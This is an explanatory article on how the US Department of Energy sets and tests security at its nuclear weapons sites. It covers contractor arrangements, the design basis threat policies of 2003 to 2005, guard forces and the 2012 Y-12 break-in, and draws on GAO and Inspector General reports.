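# How the US Department of Energy sets security for nuclear weapons sites, and the 2012 break-in at Y-12

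## How the weapons sites are run, guarded and tested

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the plants and laboratories that make the country's nuclear weapons. Private companies run them, and DOE sets out in a classified policy which attackers those companies must be able to defeat. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences at one of the sites, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, and defaced the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Y-12 had long been considered one of the most secure facilities in the United States and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) concluded that the break-in raised serious questions about the site's overall approach to security and about plans to reduce federal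 oversight of the weapons sites.

### Public property, private operators

DOE and its predecessors have built nuclear weapons since the Manhattan Project of the 1940s. At each site a management and operating (M&O) contractor does the daily work, such as examining weapons from the stockpile or refurbishing them to make them last longer. *Nuclear Security* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists seven such sites under the main weapons agency. Three are research laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and four are production and testing sites (Y-12, the Pantex Plant in Texas, the Kansas City Plant and the Nevada National Security Site).

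Contractors also guard the sites. They hire, train and equip the armed guards, whom DOE calls the protective force. They also maintain the cameras, alarms and fences, and supply the people who evaluate each site's security risks. At most sites the M&O contractor employs the guards directly. At Los Alamos it hires a subcontractor, and in Nevada the guards work for a separate company with its own government contract.

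Until the break-in, Y-12 used the same arrangement as Nevada, with one company looking after the alarms and cameras and another employing the guards who relied on them. This division had already caused problems by October 2006, when the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the weapon ports in 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company had a chance to correct the measurement before construction but did not pass the information on.

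The present federal structure dates from 1999, when Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. DOE had gone through a run of cost overruns and security incidents at the weapons laboratories. In June of that year, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had described the department's management of the laboratories as "science at its best" and "security at its worst". The board blamed disarray, neglect and arrogance, and urged Congress to create a new organisation with a clear mission and much simpler lines of authority.

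The lines of authority were arguably still not simple, because two parts of the department could write security rules for the same site. The Secretary of Energy and the Deputy Secretary can direct the NNSA Administrator and set policy for him. The Administrator can also issue NNSA policies, which stand unless the Secretary disapproves them. The chief of NNSA's headquarters security office, the Office of Defense Nuclear Security (DNS), reports to the Administrator but has direct access to the Secretary on security matters. Most sites also have an NNSA site office, which administers the contract and oversees the contractor day to day. A separate DOE office outside NNSA, in later years the Office of Health, Safety and Security (HSS), wrote the department's security policy and inspected the sites.

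Neither could bind a company just by issuing a rule. A procurement provision titled *Contract clause* requires federal contracting officers to insert a standard text, *Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), in M&O contracts. Under that text, the contractor must obey every applicable law and regulation, whether or not it is listed. But DOE directives bind the contractor only if they appear on "List B", an appendix to the contract.

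The contracting officer can change List B without the company's consent, but must give notice first. The company then has 30 days to say how the change would affect cost, funding, technical performance and schedule. If the officer goes ahead, he must tell the company at least 30 days before the change takes effect, and the two sides work out any adjustment to price or timetable. The company must pass the requirements on to its subcontractors to the extent needed for its own compliance. In practice, DOE can impose nearly any security rule it wants, but the company can tell it the expected cost first. The rules in force at a site are the ones in its contract, which may not be DOE's newest.

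### What the guards protect, and from whom

DOE grades plutonium and highly enriched uranium by quantity and form. Category I, the top grade, covers specified amounts of material in three groups. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) lists these as assembled weapons and test devices; pure products, such as major weapon components and metal that a thief could recast; and high-grade materials, such as oxides, carbides and solutions. The worst outcomes include the detonation of a weapon, the theft of material for an illegal one, the scattering of radioactive material, and the use of an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb that attackers might assemble and set off at the site. Smaller quantities fall into Categories II to IV. None of these could produce a nuclear explosion alone, but someone could steal enough of them to accumulate a Category I amount, so they also need protection. In 2014, four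 of NNSA's seven sites handled Category I material.

These sites are harder to guard because they are working factories and laboratories. NNSA's *Design Basis Threat*, a notice on the agency's website in early 2009, called it a major challenge to keep the material well protected while leaving it accessible to those who need it for their work.

No site can prepare for every conceivable attack, so DOE specifies in advance which attackers a site must be able to defeat. This set of adversaries, with their numbers, weapons and skills, is called the design basis threat (DBT). DOE's classified threat policy has also had this name for most of the period. DOE raised the threat in 2003 and renamed the policy in 2008. The contractor must supply enough guards and equipment to defeat the adversaries in the policy. DOE has traditionally taken these adversaries from the Postulated Threat, an assessment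 of terrorist threats to nuclear weapons facilities by the intelligence community, chiefly the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The 1999 DBT, for example, used exactly the number of terrorists in the 1998 Postulated Threat.

DOE does not have to follow the assessment, which leaves decisions about security risks to policy offices. Planning for more attackers is expensive because it requires more guards on every shift, and guards have made up around 60 percent of NNSA's budget for physical security. According to an internal DOE analysis that GAO cited in 2004, political and budgetary pressure and an apparent desire to limit the size of the protective forces seem to have played a significant role in setting the terrorist numbers in earlier DBTs. A DBT therefore reflects both the expected threat and what the department is willing to pay for.

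The DBT covers terrorists, criminals, psychotics, disgruntled employees, violent activists and spies. It also covers insiders, meaning people with authorised, unescorted access to any part of a DOE facility or programme, who may act alone or help an outside group. DOE routinely assumes that the terrorist group has such help. Terrorists largely determine the size of the defence because they are generally the hardest adversary to defeat. But a site ready for terrorists is not necessarily ready for everybody else, since guards who have trained for a gunfight may be poorly prepared for a trespasser who does not intend to steal uranium or fight.

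What the guards must prevent depends on what the attackers could do with the material once they reached it. DOE uses three protection strategies:

- **Denial of access.** The guards must stop the attackers before they can lay hands on the material. DOE may require this where attackers could build an improvised nuclear device on the spot, since by then recapture would come too late.
- **Denial of task.** The attackers may get to the target, but the guards must stop them before they complete a specific job, such as making off with a nuclear weapon or test device.
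- **Containment with recapture.** Where the likely aim is to steal material and not a weapon, the guards must keep the thieves from escaping the facility and retake the material as soon as possible. This takes specially trained response teams.

### From the alarm to the guards

The sites arrange their defences in layers, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. The layers include fences, vehicle barriers, sensors, turnstiles, detectors for metal and nuclear material, hardened buildings and vaults. A "two-person" rule keeps anyone from being alone with nuclear material.

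Detection comes first, when a sensor registers a disturbance or a guard at a gate finds something wrong. Somebody then has to assess the alarm, which means finding out what caused it, because animals, weather and faulty wiring can also set off a sensor. Usually an operator does this by looking at a camera picture. NNSA's procedures called for cameras with fixed positions and lenses, at least partly because an intruder could watch a moving camera turn and slip past it. If nobody assesses the alarm, the guards have no reason to respond, so detecting the intruder does not help stop them.

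When security equipment breaks, the site uses a compensatory measure, a substitute for the failed device. If a camera is out, an officer goes to look in person. GAO gives larger examples, such as posting additional guards or curtailing operations until the site can protect the material better. Sending an officer is sensible for a day or two, but walking or driving to a fence takes longer than checking a screen.

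Those seconds matter because the third function, delay, helps only after somebody has noticed the attack. Walls, locks and fences then hold the attackers up while the guards are on their way. The last function is response. DOE officials told GAO that they expected any terrorist attack to be short and violent, and over before outside help could arrive. The protective force would have to win by itself, so it has automatic weapons, night vision equipment and body armour.

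A training module from DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory illustrates the timing with a hypothetical theft that takes 130 seconds at a site whose guards need 50 seconds to respond. The last column here is calculated by subtraction.

| What the thieves do | Seconds it takes | Seconds left afterwards | Guards' margin if the alarm comes at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge the perimeter | 30 | 100 | 50 |
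| Get through the building door | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Break into the storage room | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Open containers, gather material | 15 | 35 | too late by 15 |
| Leave the building | 15 | 20 | too late by 30 |
| Cross back over the perimeter | 20 | 0 | too late by 50 |

The critical detection point is the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time, which here is the building door. If the operator takes 30 seconds to decide whether the alarm is real, the guards effectively need 80 seconds, and only an alarm at the perimeter gives them that long. If the site must practise denial of access, the guards have to stop the thieves before they get through the storage room door, which takes them 80 seconds. Even if the alarm sounds as the thieves clear the perimeter, the guards arrive just as the door gives way. Denial of access therefore requires earlier detection, stronger doors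 or guards posted closer to the material, all of which cost money.

### Putting a number on it

Public security engineering condenses the sequence into a formula, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter of a training course, states as follows:

system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that enough guards arrive before the attackers finish to force them to stop and fight. Its probability is the chance that at least one alarm detects the attackers at or before the critical detection point. If the alarms detect independently, the analyst multiplies the chances that each one misses and subtracts the result from 1. Neutralization means that the guards, after interrupting the attack, gain complete control by killing or capturing the attackers or making them flee.

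Some invented figures for the theft above show how the parts interact. Suppose the perimeter alarm detects the thieves 80 percent of the time and the alarm at the building door 50 percent. An alarm in the storage room comes too late to count. The probability of interruption is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9. If the guards win 80 percent of their fights, the system's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the operator ignores half of the perimeter alarms, interruption falls to 0.7 and effectiveness to 0.56, even though the sensors and guards are as good as before. If nobody assesses any alarm, both are zero regardless of the guards' skill.

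Attackers can choose their route, so the analyst repeats the calculation for every path to the target and uses the lowest result as the site's score. A Sandia National Laboratories course teaches a shortcut for calculating the effectiveness of a single path, but calls it "now-discredited" and keeps it only because classroom time is short. In practice, analysts turn the path into a detailed attack plan and test it in computer simulations and mock battles. The inputs also need checking. In January 2007, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that half of the canine teams it had watched at selected sites failed the explosives part of their test.

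The measure is still in use and is spreading. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, propose it as an optional standard for commercial reactors, based on DOE's assessment process and a pilot study at the Monticello nuclear plant. They object that current rules bar reactor operators from making changes that reduce the effectiveness of their security plans. A voluntary improvement therefore becomes a permanent obligation, so operators hesitate to make one. Under a minimum score against the DBT, an operator could replace one security measure with another as long as the total score stayed above the minimum.

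A second formula brings in the stakes:

risk = likelihood of attack × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence

The likelihood is the chance of an attack in a given period. The middle term is the chance that an attack succeeds if it happens, which is 28 percent in the example. The consequence is a value for the harm, often on a scale where the worst case is 1. Nobody has a good way to estimate how often terrorists will attack a plutonium store, so analysts often assume that an attack happens and leave the likelihood out. They call the result conditional risk.

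Leaving out the likelihood of an attack solves only part of the problem, because the assessment still misses any attack that nobody on the team has thought of. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) advised against using more quantitative or more precise risk figures to balance cost, security and operations at the weapons sites. The council found no comprehensive analytical basis for listing the strategies that a creative and deliberate attacker might use, or for assigning probabilities to them. It did see value in structured ways of thinking about risk, and perhaps both formulas are best used for that.

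DOE's own version is secret. It rates risk as high, medium or low. Each level has classified numerical values, which DOE derives from an equation that compares the terrorist group's abilities with the effectiveness of the site's guards and systems. DOE's Office of Security completed a new equation in December 2002. The old one had drawn technical objections and did not give sites credit for the full range of their layered defences. When GAO reported on the change in April 2004, officials expected sites to need at least another year to adopt the new equation fully, because staff needed training and the method needed data from more simulations and mock attacks.

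### Who checks, and who accepts the risk

Before 2009, several parties checked a site's security, starting with the contractor itself. The contractor assessed its own work regularly, and DOE encouraged it to find its own problems. Its records were not always reliable. In June 2005, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that guards on the Oak Ridge Reservation, where Y-12 is located, had signed attendance rosters for training they had not received. They had spent about 40 percent less time on combat-readiness refresher training than planned, but official reports listed the planned hours as hours completed.

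Every year the site office surveyed the contractor's whole security operation. The survey took about two weeks and covered programme management, the guards, information security, nuclear material accounting and personnel vetting. The survey team, which could draw on experts from other sites, rated performance as satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. The contractor had to correct every deficiency the team found.

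Roughly every 18 months, the sites were inspected by DOE's Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, which was separate from both the contractor and NNSA. HSS later took over its role. Inspections lasted days or weeks and usually included a force-on-force test, in which mock terrorists attack the site and the protective force must repel them. This is the most realistic check because it tests alarms, radios, tactics and nerves together, but the result is unreliable if the defenders know what is coming. In January 2004 the Inspector General reported that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, which may have compromised the result. The Inspector General's inspectors also heard of improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

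The sites also used mock attacks in their own vulnerability assessments, along with computer models and advice from outside experts such as US Special Forces. Each site put the results in a classified Site Safeguards and Security Plan. The plan lists the known weaknesses and the strategies for dealing with them, and formally records how much risk the contractor and DOE are willing to accept. DOE policy specifies which federal and contractor employees may decide to accept risk.

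DOE has historically aimed for low risk with Category I material, and it could demand immediate compensatory measures if a serious weakness raised the risk. It had no clear rule about what should happen next until September 2003, three years after its Inspector General recommended one. From then on, sites had to formally report any high risk to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy within 24 hours, and both high and moderate risks required corrective action and regular reports. These requirements applied only once someone had identified the risk as high or moderate, and the contractor's own staff did much of the risk evaluation at a site.

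## The attacks of 2001 and the threat policy of 2003

On 11 September 2001, DOE's threat policy was still the 1999 DBT, which officials soon realised was obsolete. The attacks suggested that terrorists might come in larger groups, use bigger vehicle bombs and be more intent on causing mass casualties than DOE had assumed in 1999. The old policy stayed in force for about 21 months, until May 2003. In the meantime, DOE tried to compensate mainly by using more guards.

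### Higher alert levels and tired guards

DOE calls its alert levels security conditions. Within hours of the attacks, its sites moved from level 4 (low terrorist threat) to level 2 (high), which required nearly 30 additional measures. Sites put more guards on duty, gave them heavier weapons, and inspected more vehicles and badges. They also kept the public further from sensitive areas to protect against large truck bombs. After October 2001 they dropped to an enhanced level 3, which became their usual level, but they returned to level 2 several times over the next two years.

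Most of the extra cost was overtime. In its April 2004 report, GAO put the unplanned spending at between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week for each site. At a House subcommittee hearing on the report that month, NNSA Administrator Linton Brooks estimated that heightened alert cost about $560,000 a day, or $3.9 million a week. That is more than twice what nine sites would spend at the top of GAO's range, so the two estimates probably measure different things.

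The overtime also wore the guards out. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Department's Protective Forces* (2003) found that Pantex alone had used an additional 281,739 hours of overtime since the attacks, at a cost of about $13.3 million. Some sites denied guards their vacations, and some guards missed promotion because they could not get the specialised training they needed. NNSA officials told the auditors that guards at three of its nine sites were fatigued, which could make them less effective. At the 2004 hearing, Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, said that guards at Oak Ridge were working 70 hours a week for weeks on end.

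NNSA increased its authorised guard positions by 17 percent, to 2,319, and the DOE Office of Inspector General expected annual guard costs to rise by 67 percent, to more than $251 million. Hiring was a slow remedy, however, because many posts required a "Q" clearance, DOE's higher level, and new guards at Los Alamos waited up to a year and a half for one. In December 2002, clearance problems kept more than 400 NNSA guards, 22 percent of the total, from some or all of their duties. Pantex and the Nevada Test Site used a faster procedure that cost $500 to $1,000 more than the routine one and made guards fully available up to six months sooner. Several other sites did not make full use of it, although it had existed for years.

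Nobody knew how much the alert measures improved security. Sites had run limited tests of some, such as vehicle checkpoints, but GAO found that most sites had not assessed the measures with computer models or full-scale mock attacks. DOE's independent inspectors initially cut back their own mock attacks because the alert already had guards working so much overtime. The inspectors had planned to test sites against a stronger enemy than the one in the 1999 DBT, but did so only once before DOE issued the new policy. The alert also interfered with longer-term improvements. One site, for example, put off buying weapons and ammunition that could stop armoured vehicles.

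### The denial order of October 2001

On 3 October 2001, the Secretary of Energy, Spencer Abraham, issued a classified order telling all sites to plan for and adopt a "denial" strategy. The reasoning after 11 September was that an attacker willing to die while setting off a crude bomb does not need to get out of the site.

The sites did not fully carry out the order, partly because they disagreed about what it required. DOE's guidance on denial had varied over the years. Some NNSA sites already practised denial of access, and others denial of task. Most of the sites under DOE's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former weapons plants, still relied on containment with recapture.

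The other obstacle was money. Some sites without a denial strategy estimated that full compliance would cost about $30 million to $200 million. The order also called for more performance tests, and a security official at one NNSA site thought the site would need to hold as many as 30 full-scale mock attacks a year. With guards already working heavy overtime, the sites generally did not hold these tests. The 2003 policy eventually replaced the order with separate definitions of denial of access and denial of task, and specified when each applied.

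### Drafting a new policy

The chronology in the GAO report shows how long DOE spent waiting for the Postulated Threat, the intelligence assessment on which it normally based the DBT:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | DOE and the Pentagon draft a joint interim threat statement. They abandon it later in 2002 because neither wants to act without the Postulated Threat. |
| January 2002 | DOE's Office of Security tells DOE programmes to start planning for more attackers than in the 1999 DBT. |
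| April 2002 | The intelligence community misses its original target date for the Postulated Threat. |
| May 2002 | DOE produces its first draft DBT and labels it an interim product. |
| August 2002 | A second draft introduces the graded approach, with different numbers of attackers for different sites. |
| December 2002 | DOE produces a third draft. |
| January 2003 | The intelligence community releases the Postulated Threat, about nine months late. |
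| April 2003 | DOE produces a fourth draft, the first to consider the finished Postulated Threat. |
| May 2003 | The Deputy Secretary of Energy signs the new DBT. |

The intelligence agencies had many other demands on them after the attacks, but they and the other organisations involved also argued over how large future threats would be and who could afford to meet them. James Noel of GAO told the House subcommittee that analysts had debated, for example, whether the 11 September hijackers were one group of 19 or 20 people or four groups of four or five. The answer mattered because it affected how many attackers a single site should expect. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, thought the debate should have lasted about two minutes, since the hijackers had obviously coordinated their attacks.

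DOE's own procedure was slow too. Its rules for making policy emphasised consensus and typically allowed 60 days for comments and another 60 for resolving disagreements. The Office of Security sent its drafts to programme and field offices, and the field offices passed them on to the contractors. The office considered the comments and often worked them into the next draft. The contractors, who would have to meet the new standard, could therefore try to change it before it was issued, and their contracts also gave them the right to state its cost afterwards. From May 2002 until May 2003, DOE refused to show the drafts to GAO.

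The Office of Security's policy director said his staff had worked as fast as they could, given the late assessment and the department's rules. This is partly convincing, since DOE finished the DBT within about four months of the Postulated Threat's release. But GAO noted that DOE had been working on the DBT for most of the period, and considered the search for consensus a key reason for the delay. DOE had also told its programmes as early as January 2002 to plan for more attackers. It could perhaps have set a binding provisional number then and corrected it later.

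Until the new policy arrived, the environmental management sites continued to use the 1999 DBT to assess their weaknesses and write their security plans. NNSA largely stopped writing such plans during this period, although it tested a new way of analysing its sites.

### The "funding basis threat"

Officials at all levels of DOE told GAO that concern over resources had played a large role in the new DBT. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the maximum threat the department could afford. After the attacks, an NNSA task force had identified more than 80 security projects costing over $2 billion in total. NNSA and the environmental management office together were then spending less than $900 million a year on physical security.

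At the hearing on the GAO report, Shays suggested that "dollar-based threat" might be a better name for the design basis threat. Brooks denied that cost had driven the Secretary's decisions, although he was sure somebody had worried about it. Glenn Podonsky, who had recently taken charge of both DOE's security policy and its independent inspections, said that Abraham had raised the numbers in the draft that reached him. Podonsky knew of no proof that money had determined the numbers, but he found it inconceivable that cost had not been a consideration at some point. Noel acknowledged that GAO had never found anyone ordering a smaller threat to save a particular amount.

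Nobody at the hearing thought that DOE should ignore cost, but they disagreed about when it should enter the decision. Podonsky recalled a 1996 test in which he had asked Navy SEALs to play the attackers. Their commander told him that in a real attack he would bring as many men as he needed. No fixed number of guards could guarantee a site's safety against such an enemy, and Shays agreed that DOE could not post 10,000 people at every site. Noel thought that DOE should first establish the threat, then look at the budget, and formally accept some risk if it could not afford the full defence.

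An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose intelligence analysts expect 12 attackers, but a site can afford to defeat only 6. If the policy requires a defence against 12, the site falls short, and a named official has to accept the risk or find more money. The same site with the same guards would pass if the policy required a defence against only 6. The danger would be unchanged, but it would no longer appear in the site's risk rating. Because the actual numbers are secret, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

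### More attackers for whole weapons

Under the 1999 DBT, every site with Category I material had to defend against the same relatively small group of terrorists. The 2003 DBT introduced what DOE called a graded threat approach. DOE judged that terrorists would find a complete nuclear weapon or test device more attractive than plutonium or uranium alone. Sites with weapons or test devices therefore had to be ready for substantially more attackers than sites that made weapon components or stored surplus plutonium. Every site still had to plan for more attackers than the 1999 DBT had required.

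The increase was less impressive when compared with the Postulated Threat. The intelligence community expected a small to medium-sized group in most cases, but considered a larger one possible if terrorists thought an important strategic goal required it. According to GAO, only the sites and operations that handled weapons had to prepare for a force near the lower end of this range. The others had to prepare for a significantly smaller force, about the size DOE had assumed in the early 1980s.

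The new policy also based each site's protection strategy on the material it held. One NNSA site, for example, had to use denial of task to prevent the theft of a weapon. Sites with nuclear material but no weapons could generally rely on containment with recapture. They needed a denial strategy if the Secretary decided that terrorists could build an improvised nuclear device there. A team of weapons designers and security specialists was to advise him. Information about this danger had been so tightly restricted that some environmental management sites had received none about their own exposure.

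DOE's independent inspectors raised the sharpest objection to the graded approach. They argued that a site where terrorists could build one of these improvised devices should meet the same standard as a site with finished weapons, because the worst outcome at both was a nuclear explosion. GAO agreed. It was not persuaded that the two kinds of explosion differed enough in their ability to kill many people or cause public panic to justify planning for fewer terrorists at sites where an improvised device could be built. Brian told the subcommittee that Y-12 held hundreds of tons of highly enriched uranium and was a prime target for terrorists who wanted to create an improvised device within minutes.

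Brooks defended the distinction at the hearing on the GAO report. He argued that terrorists who captured uranium would still have to turn it into a weapon. He said that DOE had analysed the physics and the weapons design, and had concluded that getting a weapon this way was harder than capturing a finished one, so finished weapons deserved the highest protection. Podonsky was less confident that a new review would confirm the policy.

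Brooks and GAO were partly addressing different questions. Brooks considered the chance that terrorists would succeed after reaching the material, while GAO considered the harm if they did. An estimate of risk needs both. But even if making an improvised device is harder than detonating a weapon, terrorists would not necessarily bring fewer people to do it. If anything, they might bring more because the job is harder, as the Postulated Threat allowed.

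Some DOE officials and an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense went further and opposed any grading of the number of attackers. They thought DOE should not let its judgement about a target change how many terrorists it assumed might attack it. Their objection resembles Noel's point about money. DOE could give weapons priority in other ways, such as stricter protection strategies, without telling the other sites to expect fewer attackers than the intelligence community expected.

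### Why DOE went below the intelligence estimate

Officials in DOE's Office of Security gave GAO three reasons for departing from the Postulated Threat. The first was that they believed it applied only to sites with completed weapons and test devices. But GAO found that the 1998 and 2003 editions both covered nuclear weapons and special nuclear material (the official term for plutonium and highly enriched uranium) without distinguishing between them.

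A better argument was that the Postulated Threat described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while the DBT covered sites in the United States over five. Brooks told the subcommittee that terrorists inside the country could not expect help from the government, meaningful support from the population or nearby supply bases. GAO replied that the 1998 edition of the Postulated Threat had distinguished between threats at home and abroad, but that the intelligence community had dropped this distinction in 2003 because of the possible implications of the September 2001 attacks. This reasonably answers the point about geography, but it does not address the shorter time horizon, for which DOE relied on its own experts' opinion of the largest credible threat in the near term.

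The officials' remaining reason was that the Postulated Threat was a reference guide that they did not have to follow rigidly. GAO acknowledged that the document's wording supported them. GAO could cite only precedent against them, and precedent did not oblige DOE to use the intelligence community's number again. But DOE had copied that number in 1999, when it was lower, and stopped when it rose.

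### New kinds of attack, with weak standards

The 2003 DBT also covered attacks that the old one had largely left out. In 1998, DOE had decided that terrorists would not be attracted to scattering radioactive material at a site that met basic security requirements. Sites now had to plan against radiological, chemical and biological sabotage, including at places such as waste stores and science laboratories. DOE relied on other federal agencies to stop attacks by aircraft, and expected sites to limit the damage by how they stored material and designed new buildings.

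GAO welcomed the broader scope but doubted the standards for protecting against sabotage. For radiological sabotage, DOE considered only acute doses of radiation, so an attack could seem tolerable even if it caused cancers for decades. DOE itself had calculated that a plutonium release at one NNSA site could contaminate several hundred square miles and ultimately cause thousands of cancer deaths. For biological sabotage, DOE used laboratory safety standards, which are not designed to keep attackers out. For chemical sabotage, it told sites to protect themselves to "industry standards", although GAO had reported in March 2003, two months before the DBT came out, that no such standards existed.

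### Effective immediately, but not until 2006

The Deputy Secretary wrote in the covering memo that the new DBT was effective immediately, but that sites would implement much of it in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean that inspectors should measure them against the 1999 DBT until the end of fiscal year 2006. One NNSA site was preparing to start new operations with nuclear material in 2003 under security plans that did not satisfy even the old policy. NNSA postponed the work after DOE's independent inspectors discovered this.

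In September 2003, the Deputy Secretary tried to clear up the confusion by requiring new and restarted operations to comply at once and existing ones to report their progress quarterly. He also told the Office of Security to issue more specific guidance by 22 October, but it did not do so until 30 January 2004. The final list of weapons and tactics that attackers might use, a classified companion to the DBT, followed in February, nine months after sites had learned how many terrorists to expect.

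DOE approved the sites' implementation plans that same month, before it had decided which sites faced the danger of improvised nuclear devices. The Deputy Secretary issued guidance on this in early April 2004, and GAO warned that it could be very costly for some sites. In June 2004, GAO listed this timing among the problems facing five sites outside NNSA, whose plans all predated the guidance.

DOE included no money for the new DBT in its budgets for fiscal years 2003 and 2004. It received additional security funds in those years but spent most of them on the higher alert levels. For 2005 it requested $134 million for NNSA, the transport of nuclear material and the environmental management sites. Officials considered the figures behind this request generally poor, because most sites had not finished the vulnerability assessments that would show what they needed. The estimates also left out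 the cost of closing buildings and moving material to fewer places, which other budgets covered.

Most sites expected to need two to five years to comply, even with adequate funding, so GAO doubted that all of them would meet the deadline at the end of fiscal year 2006. It concluded that sites unable to counter the new threat for several years should be considered at higher risk under the 2003 DBT than under the 1999 one. The risk was higher because DOE was now measuring the same guards and fences against a more realistic enemy. As an invented example, if a site could defeat the 1999 attackers 90 percent of the time but the larger 2003 group only 60 percent, an attack's measured chance of success would rise from 10 to 40 percent on the day the policy changed.

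Inspectors had found fundamental security problems at two or more sites that would make compliance difficult, and the risk at most sites would remain largely unknown until they completed their assessments. Brooks was more optimistic, telling the subcommittee that Pantex and the office that transports weapons were already prepared for the new threat and that every NNSA site would be by the deadline. He also said that no weapons or nuclear material were at risk in the weapons complex. When the subcommittee's counsel questioned this, he explained that he meant the material was adequately protected, not that there was no risk.

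Podonsky said at the same hearing that, because of the subcommittee's work and the GAO report, he had instructions to re-examine the DBT within 30 to 60 days. Abraham publicly confirmed the review on 7 May 2004. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Government Reform Subcommittee*, Brian welcomed the review and the April directive that sites exposed to improvised nuclear devices adopt a denial strategy. The existing DBT had taken 21 months to write and was less than a year old, and most sites were still working out how to meet it.

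## Tougher rules and missed deadlines, 2004 to 2007

Abraham's review took about five months, and in October 2004 DOE issued a new DBT with a larger terrorist threat than the 2003 version. In a July 2005 report, GAO attributed the change to its own April 2004 recommendations, criticism in Congress and a new review of the intelligence. Sites had until October 2008 to comply with the 2004 DBT. They still had to meet the 2003 policy by the end of September 2006, so their contractors were preparing for the 2003 threat while planning for the larger one.

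DOE replaced the 2004 policy after 13 months with Order 470.3A, dated 29 November 2005. Most sites had to meet the new order by the end of 2008.

### The secret numbers

The number of attackers and their weapons are classified in every version, and official public documents give only the direction of change. GAO wrote that the 2004 policy significantly increased the threat and required stronger protection strategies. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Implementation* (2007) described the 2005 policy as a further increase for sites with Category I material.

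POGO gave a different account of 2005, with figures. According to its *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009), the 2004 policy required guards to repel nearly as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, with far deadlier weapons and much larger truck bombs than in the 2003 version. DOE then decided that this would cost too much and lowered the number to about 75 percent of the 19, or roughly 14. According to an earlier POGO article, Pantex and the office that transports weapons stayed at the 2004 level, while the cut applied to all other sites, including those where terrorists might build an improvised nuclear device. If this is right, DOE again planned for fewer attackers at those sites than at Pantex, a difference its own inspectors had opposed in 2003.

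The Inspector General and POGO could both be correct. The audit followed up on the 2003 policy and probably used it as the baseline, while POGO compared the 2005 policy with the 2004 one. NNSA's website called the newer policy a significant increase over "the first one" and did not mention the version in between. These statements would all fit if the 2005 policy assumed a greater threat than the 2003 policy but a smaller one than the 2004 policy. Outsiders cannot check POGO's numbers against the orders. POGO also reported that in January 2006 the NNSA Administrator considered even the 2005 policy unachievable because of White House budget caps.

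### The plan for an elite guard force

GAO's July 2005 report covered the five sites outside NNSA that held Category I material, which had received less attention since 2001. These were Savannah River in South Carolina, Hanford in Washington State, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and two neighbouring laboratories in Idaho that DOE had recently merged. GAO interviewed 105 guards, about a tenth of the total. Sixty-five rated their force's readiness as high, and the sites generally met DOE's existing standards for shooting, fitness and equipment. Yet 74 of the guards were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers described in the 2004 policy, and some expected to be outgunned and overwhelmed.

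They had some reason for doubt. Guards at all five sites reported unreliable radios. Only one of the sites had armoured vehicles, although every NNSA site with Category I material had them. Another site expected its guards to fight in chemically contaminated areas with only masks and long-sleeved shirts for protection. DOE's own review in 2004 had found that the average guard was likely to take part in a force-on-force test only once every four to six years. Of the 84 guards who told GAO they had taken part in one, 38 thought it unrealistic. Some said safety rules kept them from climbing fences, running up stairwells or driving above the speed limit.

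As a remedy, DOE proposed an "elite force" modelled on the US military's Special Forces. The 2004 review had found that the guards were historically more concerned with keeping order at an industrial site than with preparing for a battle. A working group then recommended stricter fitness standards, more tactical training and units that could fight as a team. In October 2004 it also recommended considering whether to make the guards federal employees in the long term. The Deputy Secretary endorsed the group's findings in January 2005.

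The guards' employment arrangements made this hard to carry out. Guards at the five sites worked under separate contracts and union agreements. All of these would need to change, along with DOE policies and some federal regulations. Guards who could not pass the new tests would need other jobs or better retirement terms, and some contractors' managers believed they could not provide these without DOE's help. Under DOE's preliminary plans, the full benefit would come in fiscal year 2010, at least a year after the deadline for the 2004 policy.

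GAO reported in 2010 that DOE had kept the military training model and called it the Tactical Response Force. The guards remained contractor employees. Members of a U.S. Senate committee had requested the GAO study partly because of a 44-day strike at Pantex in 2007.

### Guarding fewer places

DOE could also reduce the number of places that needed such a force. At Savannah River, for example, it planned to move material from three widely separated areas into one by fiscal year 2007. The move would free more than 100 guards, allow a stronger defence of the remaining area, and perhaps cut the cost of meeting the 2004 policy by over $100 million.

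Other sites had more trouble. Hanford had planned to send most of its material to Savannah River by the end of fiscal year 2006, but Savannah River could not store some of it in its existing form and had no facilities to dispose of it permanently. DOE postponed the shipments in February 2005, which meant Hanford could have to spend about $85 million more a year on protection. In Idaho, a visiting DOE team suggested that several buildings might contain unrecognised Category I material.

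Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to dilute its material into a less attractive form. GAO found that two DOE offices had not formally agreed which of them would pay most of the security costs, estimated at $53 million a year, until the dilution was finished. DOE disputed the finding and said both offices clearly understood how the costs would be split.

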